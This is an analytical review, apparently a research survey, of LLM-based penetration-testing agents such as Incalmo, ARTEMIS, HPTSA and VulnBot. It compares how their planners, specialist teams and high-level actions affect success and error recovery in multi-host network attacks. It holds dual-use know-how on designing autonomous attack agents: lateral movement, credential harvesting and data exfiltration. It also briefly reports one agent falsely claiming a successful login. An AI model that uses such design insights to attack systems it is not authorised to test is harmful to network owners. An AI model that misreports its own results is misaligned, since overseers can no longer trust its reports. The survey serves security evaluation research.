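1. The planner starts with what it knows, such as the target's address.
2. It works out which actions it could reach from these facts, either directly or through other actions, and lists the first step towards each.
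3. A language model chooses one step from the list.
4. An agent carries out the step, following a prepared prompt in which the planner has filled in details such as the address.
5. If the effects are predictable, the planner adds them to its facts. If not, a language model or ordinary code turns the output into new facts.
6. The cycle repeats until the agent reaches its goal or runs out of actions.

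Suppose the agent tries a password and the login fails. The planner doesn't record that the agent has access to the server, so actions that need this access remain unavailable. When the planner rebuilds its list of available actions, the earlier alternatives are still there. The agent can therefore backtrack without having to remember them, while a language model planner might have forgotten them.

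The method has limits for error recovery. Classical planning is guaranteed to find a valid sequence of actions if one exists, but only among actions that someone has described. The planner also can't determine on its own why a login failed. If the language model misreads the output, it adds a false fact, and the published algorithm shows no step for removing facts, even when a service crashes or an account locks. Wang and colleagues say that the planner avoids repeating actions. This prevents loops, but an exploit that works only some of the time may need another try, which the executor would have to make.

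Wang and colleagues tested CheckMate on 120 targets from Vulhub, a public collection of vulnerable applications. It got an interactive session on the target in 88% of attempts, and the paper reports an improvement of more than 20% in success rates over Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5. On 20 tasks that both systems could complete, CheckMate cost 53% less and took 54% less time. When each task was run three times, CheckMate succeeded in all three runs on every task, and Claude Code did so on 75% of them. As in the study by Bouchari and colleagues, planning made the agent more consistent. However, most Vulhub targets contain a single vulnerable application, so these results are weak evidence of how CheckMate would perform in long attacks across a network.

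In one case, CheckMate needed three steps and Claude Code needed 26. Claude Code's first scans failed because they lacked the necessary permissions. It could have rerun them with the right permissions, but instead wrote its own scanning programs, which at first covered only some of the possible services. It eventually found the service, so it did recover, but inefficiently. CheckMate's first scan worked, so it had no such error to recover from.

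In what they call an ablation, Wang and colleagues also compared CheckMate with plain Claude Code and two enhanced versions on 20 tasks, with three runs each. One enhanced version could look up information on more than 14,000 specialised tools and modules. The other had to keep its plan in a structured file and update it after every command. All four methods got into the target at least once, but CheckMate was the cheapest, fastest and most consistent.

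This shows that giving an agent more documentation or a plan file does not produce the same savings. It doesn't isolate the planner's effect, because CheckMate also has predefined actions that supply most of each command. Wang and colleagues did not test the natural comparison, a version with those actions but no symbolic planner. The same question arises for Incalmo, which combines a planning layer with high-level actions.

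The actions also take work to prepare. *CVE2AP* (2026) points out that for most such planning models, people still write each action's preconditions and effects by hand, which requires expertise in both security and AI planning.

### Blocking the main path

Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *ZERO-APT*, tested recovery more directly by blocking the main route to the goal before the attack began. All the systems used Claude Opus 4.7 and had 20 runs each on a small Windows network. In the version with the weakest defender, which rarely detected anything, the results were:

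| System | How it plans | Successful runs (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| ZERO-APT | Separate planner that revises the plan | 18 |
| Claude Code | One general-purpose agent | 16 |
| PentestGPT | Task tree, with a person running commands | 12 |
| Aurora | Symbolic plan fixed in advance | 4 |

Aurora had succeeded in all 80 runs of the four other scenarios against this defender. Its plans were sound, but it could not change them when the route was closed. So a separate planner does not help with recovery unless it can replan. A separate planner is also not necessary, since Claude Code has none and succeeded in only two fewer runs out of 20 than ZERO-APT. That gap is too small to show that either is better.

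ZERO-APT handles different failures in different components. The executor corrects parameters and retries a failed command up to a limit. The dispatcher checks which actions have their preconditions met and requests a new subgoal from the planner if none do. The planner also changes its approach after a "judge" rules that the defender detected the last round. This matches the distinction between fixing an execution error and making a meaningful adaptation.

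In an ablation across all five scenarios, Zheng and Zhu merged the planner, dispatcher and executor into one loop and removed the judge's feedback. They measured both how often commands failed for lack of a precondition and how often a backtrack led to a successful subgoal:

| Version | Successful runs | Commands that failed for lack of a precondition | Backtracks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
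| Full ZERO-APT | 79% | 10.3% | 66% |
| Merged loop, no judge | 42% | 28.5% | 19% |
| No action library | 48% | 29.9% | 31% |

The merged version made more errors and recovered from fewer of them, so the full design appears to improve both *p* and *r*. Removing the library of 775 predefined actions had a similar effect even though the planner and judge remained, which suggests that a planner also needs workable alternatives when it changes course.

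Zheng and Zhu acknowledge that they cannot tell which change mattered more, because the same test merged the components and removed the judge. The judge may account for much of the difference, because its rulings include what the defender detected and on what evidence, and the planner receives them. A real intruder would rarely get such an explanation, and Claude Code received only a success or failure result.

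## Do teams of specialist agents recover better than a single agent?

A planner chooses the tasks in an attack, and an executor carries them out. Many designers also divide the tasks among specialist agents, so that one model instance looks only for database flaws, say, and another only for scripting flaws. This might improve recovery, because a coordinator can respond to a failure by sending an agent with a clean context and different knowledge. But a team could also do better than a single agent without recovering from any errors, either because its specialists make fewer mistakes at their own tasks or because it tries more things.

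### A manager and six specialists

An early example is HPTSA, a system for attacking websites. Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2026), in *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, give the latest results for it, though they first posted the paper in 2024. They wanted to fix a weakness of single agents, which have trouble going back to try another type of vulnerability once they have started on one. HPTSA works in a cycle:

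1. A planner explores the website and decides which pages and which types of vulnerability to try.
2. A manager chooses a specialist and sends it out.
3. The specialist attempts an attack, and its report goes back to the manager.
4. The manager sends the same specialist again with more detailed instructions, or sends a different one.

Four of the six specialists handle one type of web vulnerability each. Another uses an automated scanner, and the last is a generalist. All six have their own prompts, and most have a few documents about their type of vulnerability. The manager switches between types so the specialists don't have to.

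Zhu and colleagues tested HPTSA on copies of 14 real vulnerabilities in open-source web software, all published after GPT-4's training data ended. They call these "zero-day" vulnerabilities because the agents received no description of them, although the public already knew about them. With GPT-4, HPTSA succeeded in 18% of runs, and it exploited 42% of the vulnerabilities at least once in five runs. (The higher figure of 53%, on 15 vulnerabilities, which still appears in *AutoPentest* (2025), comes from an earlier version of the paper.)

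| Version, all on GPT-4 | Success in one attempt | Success within five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Full HPTSA | 18% | 42% |
| One generic agent in place of the specialists | about 9% | about 21% |
| Specialists without documents | about 9% | about 34% |
| Specialists chosen at random, no hierarchy | about 1% | about 7% |
| Earlier single agent | about 4% | about 21% |

The approximate figures come from ratios in the paper, and the underlying counts are small. For 70 runs, five on each of 14 vulnerabilities, the ratios are consistent with 13 successes for the full team, 6 without the specialists, 6 without the documents and 1 without the hierarchy. Chance could explain much of the gap between 13 and 6, but is very unlikely to explain the gap between 13 and 1.

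The version with a generic agent is the most useful for judging recovery. It keeps the planner and the manager, so it can still send a fresh agent after a failure, but that agent has no special knowledge. Within five attempts, it exploited about as many vulnerabilities as the earlier single agent. The ability to send another agent therefore seems to have helped little until the agents also had more task-specific knowledge, which probably raised *p*.

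That knowledge did not help every model. When Zhu and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with o3, a newer reasoning model, success fell slightly, to 16% in one attempt and 36% in five. In 30% of its attempts, o3 copied commands from the documents without adapting them to the website, which caused many "page not found" errors. Two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen 2.5 72B, exploited no vulnerabilities. They refused more often than GPT-4 and often repeated the same incorrect approach even with a manager. MetaGPT, a general-purpose team of agents, also scored 0%.

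### Recovery or another sample?

A team recovers when one specialist fails and another succeeds. But the second specialist might have done just as well going first, in which case the team only made another attempt and learned nothing from the failure. Recovery counts as meaningful adaptation only if the failure changes what the team does next.

One log that Zhu and colleagues describe contains some of each. The target was a content-management system with two of the 14 vulnerabilities. The manager sent the scripting specialist three times with generic instructions:

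- In the first run, it logged in but stopped early and listed ideas to pursue.
- In the second, it reached the administration page and exploited a flaw, though not the one in the benchmark.
- In the third, it explored more of the menus and exploited the right flaw.

The manager then sent the database specialist three times, without success. Finally it sent a specialist in forged requests, this time with instructions to focus on the administration page's menus, and one of three runs succeeded.

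Zhu and colleagues interpret this as the team combining information from different runs. This is plausible for the last specialist, whose instructions had become narrower after the earlier reports. It is less convincing for the scripting specialist, whose instructions were generic throughout, so its third run may just have been luckier. The manager also chose the database specialist straight after a success, so that choice looks more like working through a list of vulnerability types than responding to a failure.

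Zhu and colleagues did not run a direct test, which would let the manager keep sending specialists but hide their reports from it. The closest version they tested chose specialists at random, but it also lost the planner's guidance on where to look, so it may have done badly because its first attempts were worse.

A larger budget probably doesn't explain the team's advantage. An HPTSA run cost $4.39 on average, compared with $3.52 for the single agent in an earlier study, although that agent had a description of the vulnerability.

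More samples would also have had limited value. If all 14 vulnerabilities had been equally hard, an 18% success rate per run would have produced at least one success in five runs about 63% of the time. The actual figure was 42%, so HPTSA succeeded repeatedly on some targets and never on others. The attack on one target it never exploited required an address that appeared nowhere on the website. Adding specialists is unlikely to help when none of them can find where to attack.

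### Dividing the work by phase

Other teams divide an attack by phase. *VulnBot* (Kong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses separate roles for reconnaissance, scanning and exploitation. Its designers chose this structure after studying why plain Llama models failed, and attributed 42% of 203 failures to lost context. However, more than half of the lost-context failures occurred during reconnaissance, when there was no earlier phase to forget, and the paper describes models that failed to understand the initial task.

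Each role in VulnBot plans its own tasks. After each task, the system checks whether it succeeded. It keeps successful tasks in the plan and marks failed ones for review, which allows recovery within a phase. Between phases, a summariser passes on the important findings, such as the services on a machine or the account the agent now controls.

On AutoPenBench, VulnBot with Llama 3.1 405B completed 10 of 33 tasks at least once in five runs, while the same model without VulnBot completed 3. The stage at which each run ended shows where the gain came from:

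| Where the run ended | Llama 3.1 405B alone | VulnBot with the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Failed in reconnaissance | 71 | 9 |
| Failed in scanning | 47 | 32 |
| Failed in exploitation | 40 | 105 |
| Completed the task | 7 | 19 |
| Total runs | 165 | 165 |

With VulnBot, 124 runs reached exploitation, compared with 47 for the model alone, but the same 15% of those runs succeeded (19 and 7). With the smaller Llama 3.3 70B, the rate was 12% with VulnBot and 15% without. The gain therefore came from getting through the early phases, and these figures show no improvement in how the agent handled difficulties during exploitation.

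This comparison may be somewhat unfair to VulnBot because the extra runs that reached exploitation probably included harder tasks. VulnBot also had at most five steps per phase, which left little room to recover from a failed exploit.

#### What a handover can lose

A single agent has its whole history in its context until the context fills up, whereas each later agent in a team receives only what the previous one passed on. Kong and colleagues found that information from earlier phases often disappeared when they used five phases, so they reduced the number to three.

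The information lost in the summary may be what the next agent needs to recover. Kong and colleagues describe the summariser as passing on information from *successful* tasks. For example, if the scanning agent tries a password on a server and the login fails, but the summary leaves this out, the exploitation agent may try the same password again.

*PentestAgent* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of how a model can lose track of what it has already found between stages. In one, it asks for a full scan of the target during vulnerability analysis, although the results of an identical scan are already available. In the other, it asks for the target's address and operating system during exploitation, having already established both. The PentestAgent system uses separate agents for gathering intelligence, analysing vulnerabilities and exploiting them, and lets them look up stored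 information instead of keeping everything in context.

A searchable store can help agents retrieve facts they have forgotten, but it doesn't correct false ones. Shen and colleagues warn that an error can spread down the pipeline unless the system checks each output before passing it on. For example, the first agent might record the wrong version of a web server, the second might choose an exploit for that version, and the third might then debug an exploit that could never work. To recover, the third agent would need to question the original scan, even though its job is to make the exploit run.

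Peng and colleagues describe PentestAgent as a fixed pipeline without backtracking, although its executor rewrites failed commands. PentestAgent can therefore repair an execution error more easily than a mistake from an earlier stage. They found a similar problem in VulnBot, where revising the exploitation plan could not make up for poor reconnaissance.

### A live university network

A more flexible team, ARTEMIS, has no fixed phases or list of specialists. Its supervisor keeps notes and a to-do list and starts a sub-agent whenever it has something to investigate. A separate module writes a prompt for each sub-agent's task. Before the team reports a vulnerability, a "triager" tries to reproduce it and tells the supervisor if it can't, so the supervisor can catch attempts that only appeared to succeed.

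*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2026) tested ARTEMIS on a large university's computer science network, which has about 8,000 hosts. Ten professionals tested the same network for up to ten hours each. Researchers watched the agents throughout and could stop them at any time. Each participant's score combined the severity of the vulnerabilities found with the technical difficulty of finding and exploiting them.

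One version of ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. But its supervisor switched between five models and its sub-agents used Claude Sonnet 4, so this result does not isolate the scaffold. Three of the systems used GPT-5 throughout:

| Scaffold, all on GPT-5 | Valid findings | Total score | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | 6 of 11 | 53.2 | 10 hours counted |
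| Codex | 4 of 7 | 38.6 | Under 20 minutes |
| CyAgent | 4 of 5 | 19.4 | Just under 2 hours |

The sub-agents in ARTEMIS are modified copies of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so comparing the two systems comes fairly close to measuring what a team adds to a single agent. Most of the difference was in technical difficulty, where ARTEMIS scored 24.2 and Codex scored 12.6. Their severity scores were 29 and 26.

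It is hard to attribute this difference to teamwork because the systems worked for different lengths of time. Codex found four valid vulnerabilities in under 20 minutes and stopped. When the ARTEMIS supervisor decides it has finished, the program summarises the work, clears the context and starts a new session. A single Codex agent restarted in the same way for ten hours might also have found more, but Lin and colleagues did not test this. They leave ablations of the architecture to future work and had too few runs for statistical tests.

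Two other systems that Lin and colleagues class as teams also ran on GPT-5 and found nothing. MAPTA refused the task, and Incalmo stalled during early reconnaissance, which the researchers blame on its rigid task graph. Incalmo had done very well on MHBench, a set of networks that its own designers built, so a structure that suits one environment may fail in another. Incalmo may also not count as a team, because Peng and colleagues treat it as a single agent with an added layer of high-level actions.

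On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, ARTEMIS solved 48.6% with GPT-5 and CyAgent solved 45.9%. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to chance. They had not expected ARTEMIS to help much with single-machine puzzles, because it is designed to improve planning and execution on large networks.

#### Following up leads

The team's main advantage on the university network may have been that it left fewer leads unexplored. ARTEMIS ran up to eight sub-agents at once and could start one as soon as a scan found something interesting. One of the professionals noted a vulnerable server but never went back to it. Starting a sub-agent immediately avoids this mistake, but it is not recovery from a failed attempt.

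ARTEMIS was weaker at pursuing a lead in depth. The best professionals often used one vulnerability to look for more, while ARTEMIS tended to report it and move on. On one type of remote-control device, it reported minor configuration problems and missed a critical flaw that 80% of the professionals found. The flaw required using a graphical interface, which ARTEMIS handled badly. It switched to searching online for known vulnerabilities in the device's software, but this led only to the minor problems.

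ARTEMIS also missed some failures. In one case, the server returned a code that normally means success, so ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password. The server had actually sent it back to the login page, and the triager did not prevent the false report.

Lin and colleagues then tested whether ARTEMIS could find four vulnerabilities it had missed if it was given hints. They used five levels of hint, with up to two hours for each. ARTEMIS found every vulnerability with at least one level of hint. It found three of the four with the most detailed hints, and one with only the name of the machine. They conclude that it has more trouble recognising vulnerabilities than exploiting them, which is plausible, although they ran only one trial at each level. If they are right, better recovery from failed exploits would not have helped much with these four.

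### Thirteen frameworks on one model

Peng and colleagues provide a broader comparison. They ran 13 open-source frameworks with DeepSeek-V3.2 on 22 challenges from the XBOW benchmark, twice each. A success was worth 2 points on an easy challenge, 3 on a medium one and 5 on a hard one. The seven best frameworks were:

| Framework | Design | Easy (of 36) | Medium (of 54) | Hard (of 40) | Total (of 130) |
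|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTFSOLVER | Team | 36 | 42 | 10 | 88 |
| LuaN1aoAgent | Team | 26 | 42 | 15 | 83 |
| XBow-Competition | Single agent | 34 | 33 | 10 | 77 |
| SickHackShark | Team | 28 | 39 | 10 | 77 |
| Tinyctfer | Single agent | 34 | 24 | 10 | 68 |
| CyberStrikeAI | Single agent | 28 | 27 | 0 | 55 |
| newmapta | Team | 30 | 24 | 0 | 54 |

Three single-agent designs ranked in the top six on easy and medium challenges combined. The other six frameworks, all teams, scored between 18 and 48 in total. The single agents therefore did better than most teams, although the two best frameworks were both teams. This is evidence that dividing the work is not generally an advantage, but it does not show that a single agent is the best design, particularly as CyberStrikeAI took sixth place by one point.

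Two of the three single agents also include a second agent that did not run during the tests. CyberStrikeAI has one that summarises the context when it gets too long, and XBow-Competition has one for software engineering. On a longer attack, CyberStrikeAI's summariser might have run, and Peng and colleagues would then have had reason to call the system a team.

#### Why some teams did badly

The logs show several ways a team can make recovery harder. In one framework, called sub-agent, the executor passed the planner too little information about why a task had failed. The planner then often assigned a very similar task, and the executor repeated the failure. A single agent would at least have had the error message in its context.

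CHYing's planner usually offered two plans, each with a confidence rating. Its main agent often took the higher-rated one, so the alternative did not lead to any real exploration. In H-Pentest, three planners could advise the executor at the same stage, and their suggestions sometimes conflicted.

LuaN1aoAgent avoided much of this by using a reviewing agent to work out the causes of failures and by giving its agents a shared record of tasks and findings, so each could see more than a short message from the previous agent.

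The agents in CTFSOLVER, the best framework, hardly needed to communicate. One agent explores the website and suggests possible attacks. Several identical agents then try different suggestions at the same time, and the rest can stop when one succeeds. Peng and colleagues describe this stage as more like several independent single agents than close teamwork.

This is broader sampling and, like repeated retries, it can raise the success rate even if no agent can recover from a mistake. The suggestions make the attempts more varied, which should help when one line of attack is a dead end. But an agent that fails does not need to diagnose the failure, because another is already trying something else. On a defended network, several simultaneous attacks would probably be easier to detect.

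#### The case for teams on hard tasks

The case for teams is stronger when an attack is long, because a single agent's context keeps growing, while an executor in a team can work with only its own task and results. Peng and colleagues found that single agents used more tokens per call on hard challenges than most teams did.

This could matter for recovery, since models use information less well when their context is crowded. Although each call uses fewer tokens, a team may make more calls to complete the same attack, so it could still use more tokens in total.

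The scores on hard challenges don't show a clear benefit from using teams. LuaN1aoAgent, a team, did best with three successes in eight runs, but two of the single agents and the other leading teams had two each. Single agents succeeded in 4 of 24 runs and teams in 8 of 80. Four hard challenges are too few to favour either design. These are also web challenges, most of which need few steps even when difficult. A stronger test would run a single agent and a team on the same model in a network such as GOAD, with the same time limit and number of restarts, and count how often each completes a step after its first attempt fails.

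## Why do high-level actions help so much?

Incalmo passes much of the work to ordinary code, rather than to other models as the teams of specialists do. The model only chooses among high-level actions and never writes a command for a target machine. With Incalmo, Claude Sonnet 4 reached a valuable target in 37 of the 40 MHBench networks, compared with 3 for a shell agent.

The Incalmo paper first appeared as *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Autonomously Execute Multi-host Network Attacks* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025). Its ablations are unusually useful because they separate how many decisions the model makes from how reliably those decisions are carried out, two things that most scaffolds change together.

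### What went wrong in the shell

Singer and colleagues first read the logs of existing systems. The best system was a model with a shell and an expert-written prompt. They studied it most closely in the two networks where it had done best, the Equifax replica and a "4-layer chain" of 25 machines, each holding a password for another.

The researchers compared the agent's work on each network with a reference solution they had written. Depending on the model and network, 47–90% of the agent's tasks were irrelevant. For example, it tried to guess passwords that could not be guessed, or attacked services that had no usable flaw. It carried out 6–41% of the relevant tasks incorrectly. (A figure caption in the paper describes the 6–41% as a share of all tasks.) At best, about 50 of every 100 tasks would therefore be both relevant and correct, and at worst about 6.

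The label "irrelevant" depends on hindsight. Singer and colleagues applied it when a task's command and machine did not appear in the reference solution, after checking by hand for other valid solutions. But a tester who does not know the network has to rule things out, and some of that work will look irrelevant afterwards. The 47–90% therefore includes reasonable exploration as well as bad choices. The log analysis did not cover Incalmo, so there is no matching figure for how much irrelevant work it removed.

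Other systems stopped early. PentestGPT ran at most six commands, and in one run it recommended looking for vulnerabilities without suggesting how. CAI, running on Sonnet 4, used nine commands to find the web servers, tried three unrelated exploits and stopped. Neither recovered, but persisting would not have helped much if they had kept choosing exploits that didn't fit the target.

Even after the shell agent broke into a machine, its access was unreliable. It often reran the exploit for each new command instead of installing a program to keep its access. Exploits sometimes fail, so each command sent this way risked losing access to the machine. The risk grew as the attack went deeper, because reaching a distant machine meant running several exploits in a row.

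### Five actions and three services

Incalmo's model has five actions to choose from:

| Action | What the code does |
|---|---|
| Scan | Looks for machines and vulnerable services |
| Move laterally | Finds an exploit that matches a flaw on the chosen machine and runs it |
| Escalate privileges | Does the same for flaws that give administrator access |
| Find information | Searches common locations for important data and credentials |
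| Exfiltrate data | Works out a route back to the attacker's machine and copies the data along it |

The model writes a short Python function that returns a list of actions. The function can contain a loop, so the model can scan every known network or steal data from every database in a single turn. The code then runs the actions and returns the results or error messages, and the model decides what to do next.

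The function can also query two services. An environment service keeps a structured record of the machines, services and credentials found so far, which the code updates after every action. An attack-graph service uses this record to list possible routes to a given machine. It uses brute-force search, which Singer and colleagues found fast enough for networks of a few hundred machines. Several other designs also keep a record outside the model's context, though usually without a route finder.

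Another service keeps control of the machines the agent has broken into, so the agent no longer has to repeat an exploit to use a machine again. This removes one of the shell agent's main weaknesses without requiring better judgement from the model.

### Thirty-seven networks out of forty

In the main test, each system had five trials of up to 75 minutes in each network. Incalmo reached a target at least once in 37 networks, and in 28 of those it did so in all five trials. The shell agent reached a target at least once in three networks, but did not do so in all five trials in any of them.

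The 28 perfect scores are more informative than the best-of-five count. If all 40 networks had been equally difficult, perfect scores in 70% of them would imply that Incalmo succeeded in about 93% of runs. At that rate, it would almost never fail all five runs on a network, yet it did so on three. Those three networks must have contained something that Incalmo consistently could not do.

Reaching one target is also much easier than reaching them all. Across its five trials combined, Incalmo got every target in 9 networks and at least half of them in 21. The shell agent never got more than 24% of the targets in any network.

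#### Earlier versions of the results

The headline figures have changed since the first version of the paper, partly because the measure changed. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, helped to develop Incalmo and published a summary of the early results:

| | Early results | Latest results |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 10 | 40 |
| Models | Six | Claude Sonnet 4 in the main test |
| At least one target without Incalmo | 1 network | 3 networks |
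| At least one target with Incalmo | 9 networks | 37 networks |
| Every target with Incalmo | 5 networks | 9 networks |

The early results distinguished full from partial success, but in the latest version "success" means reaching at least one target, which would earlier have counted as partial. The 37 out of 40 should therefore be compared with the earlier 9 out of 10, which is almost the same rate. Incalmo reached every target in half of the networks in the early results but in fewer than a quarter in the latest. This drop doesn't show that Incalmo got worse, because the early figure combines the results of several models and the networks are mostly different.

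The shell agents improved between versions of the paper as newer models became available. In the early results, the only success without Incalmo was a single file that Claude Sonnet 3.5 took from the 4-layer chain. In a later version, Claude Sonnet 3.7 took 11 of the 25 files in that chain.

### Taking the parts away

Singer and colleagues ran their ablations on their ten hand-designed networks, or on three of them. Success again means reaching at least one target.

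| Version | What the planning model chooses from | What carries out the choice | Networks with a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Incalmo | Five high-level actions | Code | 6–9 of 10, depending on the model |
| No high-level actions | 19 low-level actions | Code | 0 of 10 with every model |
| No access to the two information services | Five high-level actions | Code | 1–5 fewer than full Incalmo |
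| No coded executors | Five high-level actions | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0 of 3 |

#### Correct commands without short plans

The version without high-level actions failed with all ten models in all ten networks. This is surprising because the models could still consult both services and had prewritten low-level actions, such as reading a file or exploiting a particular known flaw. These actions mirrored the library that Incalmo's own code uses.

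In this version, the model did not have to write exploits, which was one of the tasks shell agents most often got wrong. If shell agents failed mainly because they wrote commands badly, this version should have done well. Correct syntax therefore can't explain most of Incalmo's gain.

The test does not rule out all execution errors, since the model presumably still had to specify details such as which file to read on which machine. A fixed list of 19 actions also limits what a model can improvise. Larger models with an ordinary shell reached a target in two of these ten networks, so the list may have removed useful options. Singer and colleagues leave out the detailed results "for brevity", so it is unclear whether the agents that scored zero nearly succeeded or stalled at the first machine.

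#### Short plans without reliable code

The opposite test kept the five high-level actions but had a language model carry out each one. Claude Sonnet 3.5 did both the planning and the execution and reached no targets in any of the three networks. Singer and colleagues report similar results for Sonnet 4.

The plans in this version were as short as those in full Incalmo, so a short plan is not enough if the executor is unreliable.

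The results were much better when Singer and colleagues replaced one coded executor at a time with a model. When a model carried out only the lateral movement, for example, the agent reached a target in all three networks. The paper describes model-based executors as promising for every one of the five actions except the search for information.

Compounding errors could explain why the model managed most of the jobs separately but failed when it had to do all of them. Suppose an attack needs each of the five actions once and a model carries out each correctly 70% of the time. The attack would succeed 70% of the time if the model replaced one coded executor and the others never failed, but only 17% of the time if it replaced all five.

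The test may be somewhat unfair to the model-based executors because Singer and colleagues limited them to ten interactions per task to control costs. Some executors may have failed because they used up their interactions correcting errors before they could finish the task.

#### Less information for the planner

Removing the model's access to the two information services had a smaller effect, with Incalmo succeeding in one to five fewer networks, depending on the model. The executors could still use both services, so this test measures only what the model gained from querying them itself.

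Singer and colleagues removed the environment service and the attack-graph service together, so their result also does not show which mattered, preventing mistakes or helping with recovery. The environment service can prevent mistakes by supplying a password that the model has forgotten. The attack-graph service can prevent them by recommending a good route at the start, and it can help with recovery by listing other routes when one fails.

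The example of the difference is also confusing, because it compares GPT-4o mini without the services, which succeeded in three networks, with the larger GPT-4o with them, which succeeded in eight. This may be a typo. If it isn't, some of the gap could come from the larger model.

### Fewer chances to fail

A small extension of the earlier formula helps explain the ablations. Suppose an attack needs *n* commands. For each command, the model has to choose the right thing to do, with probability *a*, and carry it out correctly, with probability *b*. Both probabilities include any recovery from a failed attempt. A shell agent completes the attack with probability (*ab*)ⁿ.

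If the commands are already written and always work, *b* becomes 1 and the probability rises to *a*ⁿ. If code also groups the *n* commands into *m* high-level actions, the model has only *m* choices to make and the probability rises further, to *a*ᵐ. If a model, rather than code, carries out those actions, it can again get any of the original commands wrong, and the probability falls to *a*ᵐ(*ab*)ⁿ.

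With invented but plausible values of *a* = 0.85, *b* = 0.95, *n* = 30 and *m* = 6, the results are:

| Design | Success in one run | At least one success in five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Shell agent | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Predefined low-level actions | 0.8% | 4% |
| High-level actions carried out by code | 38% | 91% |
| High-level actions carried out by a model | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The ablations show a similar pattern. Fixing only the commands barely helps, because the model still has 30 chances to choose badly. Shortening only the plan does not help either, because the executor still has to get 30 commands right. The large gain appears only when reliable code handles both the commands and the choices between them.

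The model's probability of making a good choice, including after a failure, is 0.85 in every row. A gain as large as Incalmo's is therefore possible without any improvement in how the model responds to errors.

High-level actions make the real plans much shorter. Collecting all the data in the Equifax replica takes 246 tasks by the longer of the paper's two counts. In the run that Singer and colleagues describe, the planner got its first data out after about six decisions, including one detour. It could then use loops to repeat the process for the other databases. In their tests, Incalmo could collect the data from all 48 databases in 54 minutes.

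The calculation uses the same *a* for high-level and low-level decisions, but the two probably differ, which could affect the result. Choosing the right machine to attack next may be harder than choosing the next command in a familiar sequence, which would lower *a* for high-level decisions. The short list of options may also raise it. A model with only five actions cannot waste time trying to delete the command history on its own machine, as PentestGPT did.

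#### Recovery inside an action

Some recovery may happen inside a high-level action, hidden from the planner. The lateral-movement code looks for exploits that match a machine's flaws and runs them. If one exploit fails and another then works, the planner receives only a successful result. The number of recoveries counted then depends on what the evaluator treats as a step, as it does with the bundled tools that Deng and colleagues built.

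The paper doesn't report how often this happened. Such recovery would still be useful, but it would come from a fixed procedure and wouldn't show that the model had become better at diagnosing failures.

### The dead-end server

In one run in the Equifax replica, the planner did recover. Sonnet 4 scanned the outer network, found two vulnerable web servers and broke into one, but that server offered no way further into the network. The planner then broke into the other server, searched it and found the passwords for the databases.

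In this case, no command failed and the agent gained control of the first server as intended, but the assumption that this server would lead to the databases was wrong. The planner made a meaningful adaptation by leaving that server and trying the other one.

The recovery was easy, though. The first scan had already shown that both servers were vulnerable, so the alternative was obvious, and the planner only had to order the same action on a different machine. A shell agent would have had to get the exploit working again and set up another reliable connection, and it could have failed at each step.

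High-level actions can improve recovery even if the model's judgement stays the same. When each alternative takes one instruction, the agent can try more alternatives before it runs out of time or context.

The success measure is weak evidence of how often this kind of recovery happened. The passwords were on one of the two servers, chosen at random. If their location is randomized again for each trial, a planner that tries only one server would still choose correctly at least once in five trials about 97% of the time. Succeeding in all five would be much better evidence, since that planner would do so only about 3% of the time.

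Actions that take little effort to issue also make pointless repetition easy. In one trial on another network, Claude Haiku 3.5 broke into all 15 outer web servers twice. This took 35 minutes, almost half of the time limit, although the agent eventually got some data. The planner also sometimes stopped after reaching one target. It could have queried the attack-graph service to check whether other routes remained, but in many trials it did not.

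### A scan from the wrong place

In all three networks where Incalmo never succeeded, the agent had to scan twice to reach a target. It had to scan from outside the network to find a vulnerable web server, and then from inside to find a vulnerable database server that firewalls hid from the outside.

Singer and colleagues conclude that the planner did not seem to account for the fact that a scan can give different results depending on where it is run. It apparently treated its first scan of the network as complete, whereas professionals scan again from each new machine.

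These failures make it harder to distinguish adapting from repeating. A second scan would look like a repeat in a log that records only action names. But scanning from a newly captured machine tests a different assumption, and here it was the change the agent needed. Incalmo already had the necessary action, so better scanning code would not have solved the problem. The planner had to detect that its information was incomplete.

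Singer and colleagues suggest extending the attack-graph service to account for which parts of a network can reach which others. If the service then recommended an internal scan at the right moment, the agent might succeed in all three networks. That would be because the scaffold had prevented the mistake, and the model might be no better at noticing when a map is incomplete.

### Whose expertise is it?

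A sceptic could say that Incalmo succeeds because security experts have already solved most of the problem in code. They decided where to search for passwords, how to match exploits to flaws, and how to get data out of a network. On this view, the tests show the value of a good attack program but are weak evidence of what language models can do.

Anthropic's summary offers some support for this, acknowledging that the developers built some of the tools with the test scenarios in mind and that real networks would require new ones. The results with small models also support it. In the Equifax replica, Haiku 3.5 with Incalmo got the data from all the databases, while the larger Sonnet 4 with a shell got one file. (The paper gives the number of databases as 25 here and 48 elsewhere.) Since a much weaker model did so much better with the coded actions, a large part of the skill must be in the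 code.

The version with 19 low-level actions had ready-made exploits and still failed, so those alone are not enough. Knowing which small steps belong together and in what order to take them seems to be the more valuable expertise.

Singer and colleagues address the worry about tailored tools by designing the executors to work in any network. An executor queries the two services for what the agent has found and acts on the results. It does not contain the addresses or layout of a particular test. The 30 generated networks test whether this design works in unfamiliar networks, because a program chose their layout, flaws and targets at random.

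With Sonnet 4, Incalmo succeeded in at least 28 of the 30 generated networks. It had 37 successes overall, and no model succeeded in more than nine of the ten hand-designed networks. This is good evidence that the code does not depend on a particular network layout.

It is weaker evidence that Incalmo would work on an unfamiliar network outside MHBench. The generated networks contain the same general kinds of known flaws as the hand-designed ones, and the connections between their subnetworks allow all traffic. If the exploit library does not cover a machine's flaw, the lateral-movement action will fail. The planner can then choose another machine or route, but it has no shell to write its own exploit in, so the library limits recovery as well as first attempts.

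Incalmo's failure on the live university network is a further reason for doubt, although Lin and colleagues could give it only a list of targets, while most of the other systems received fuller instructions. Singer and colleagues also say their route search is adequate for a few hundred machines, and this network was far larger.

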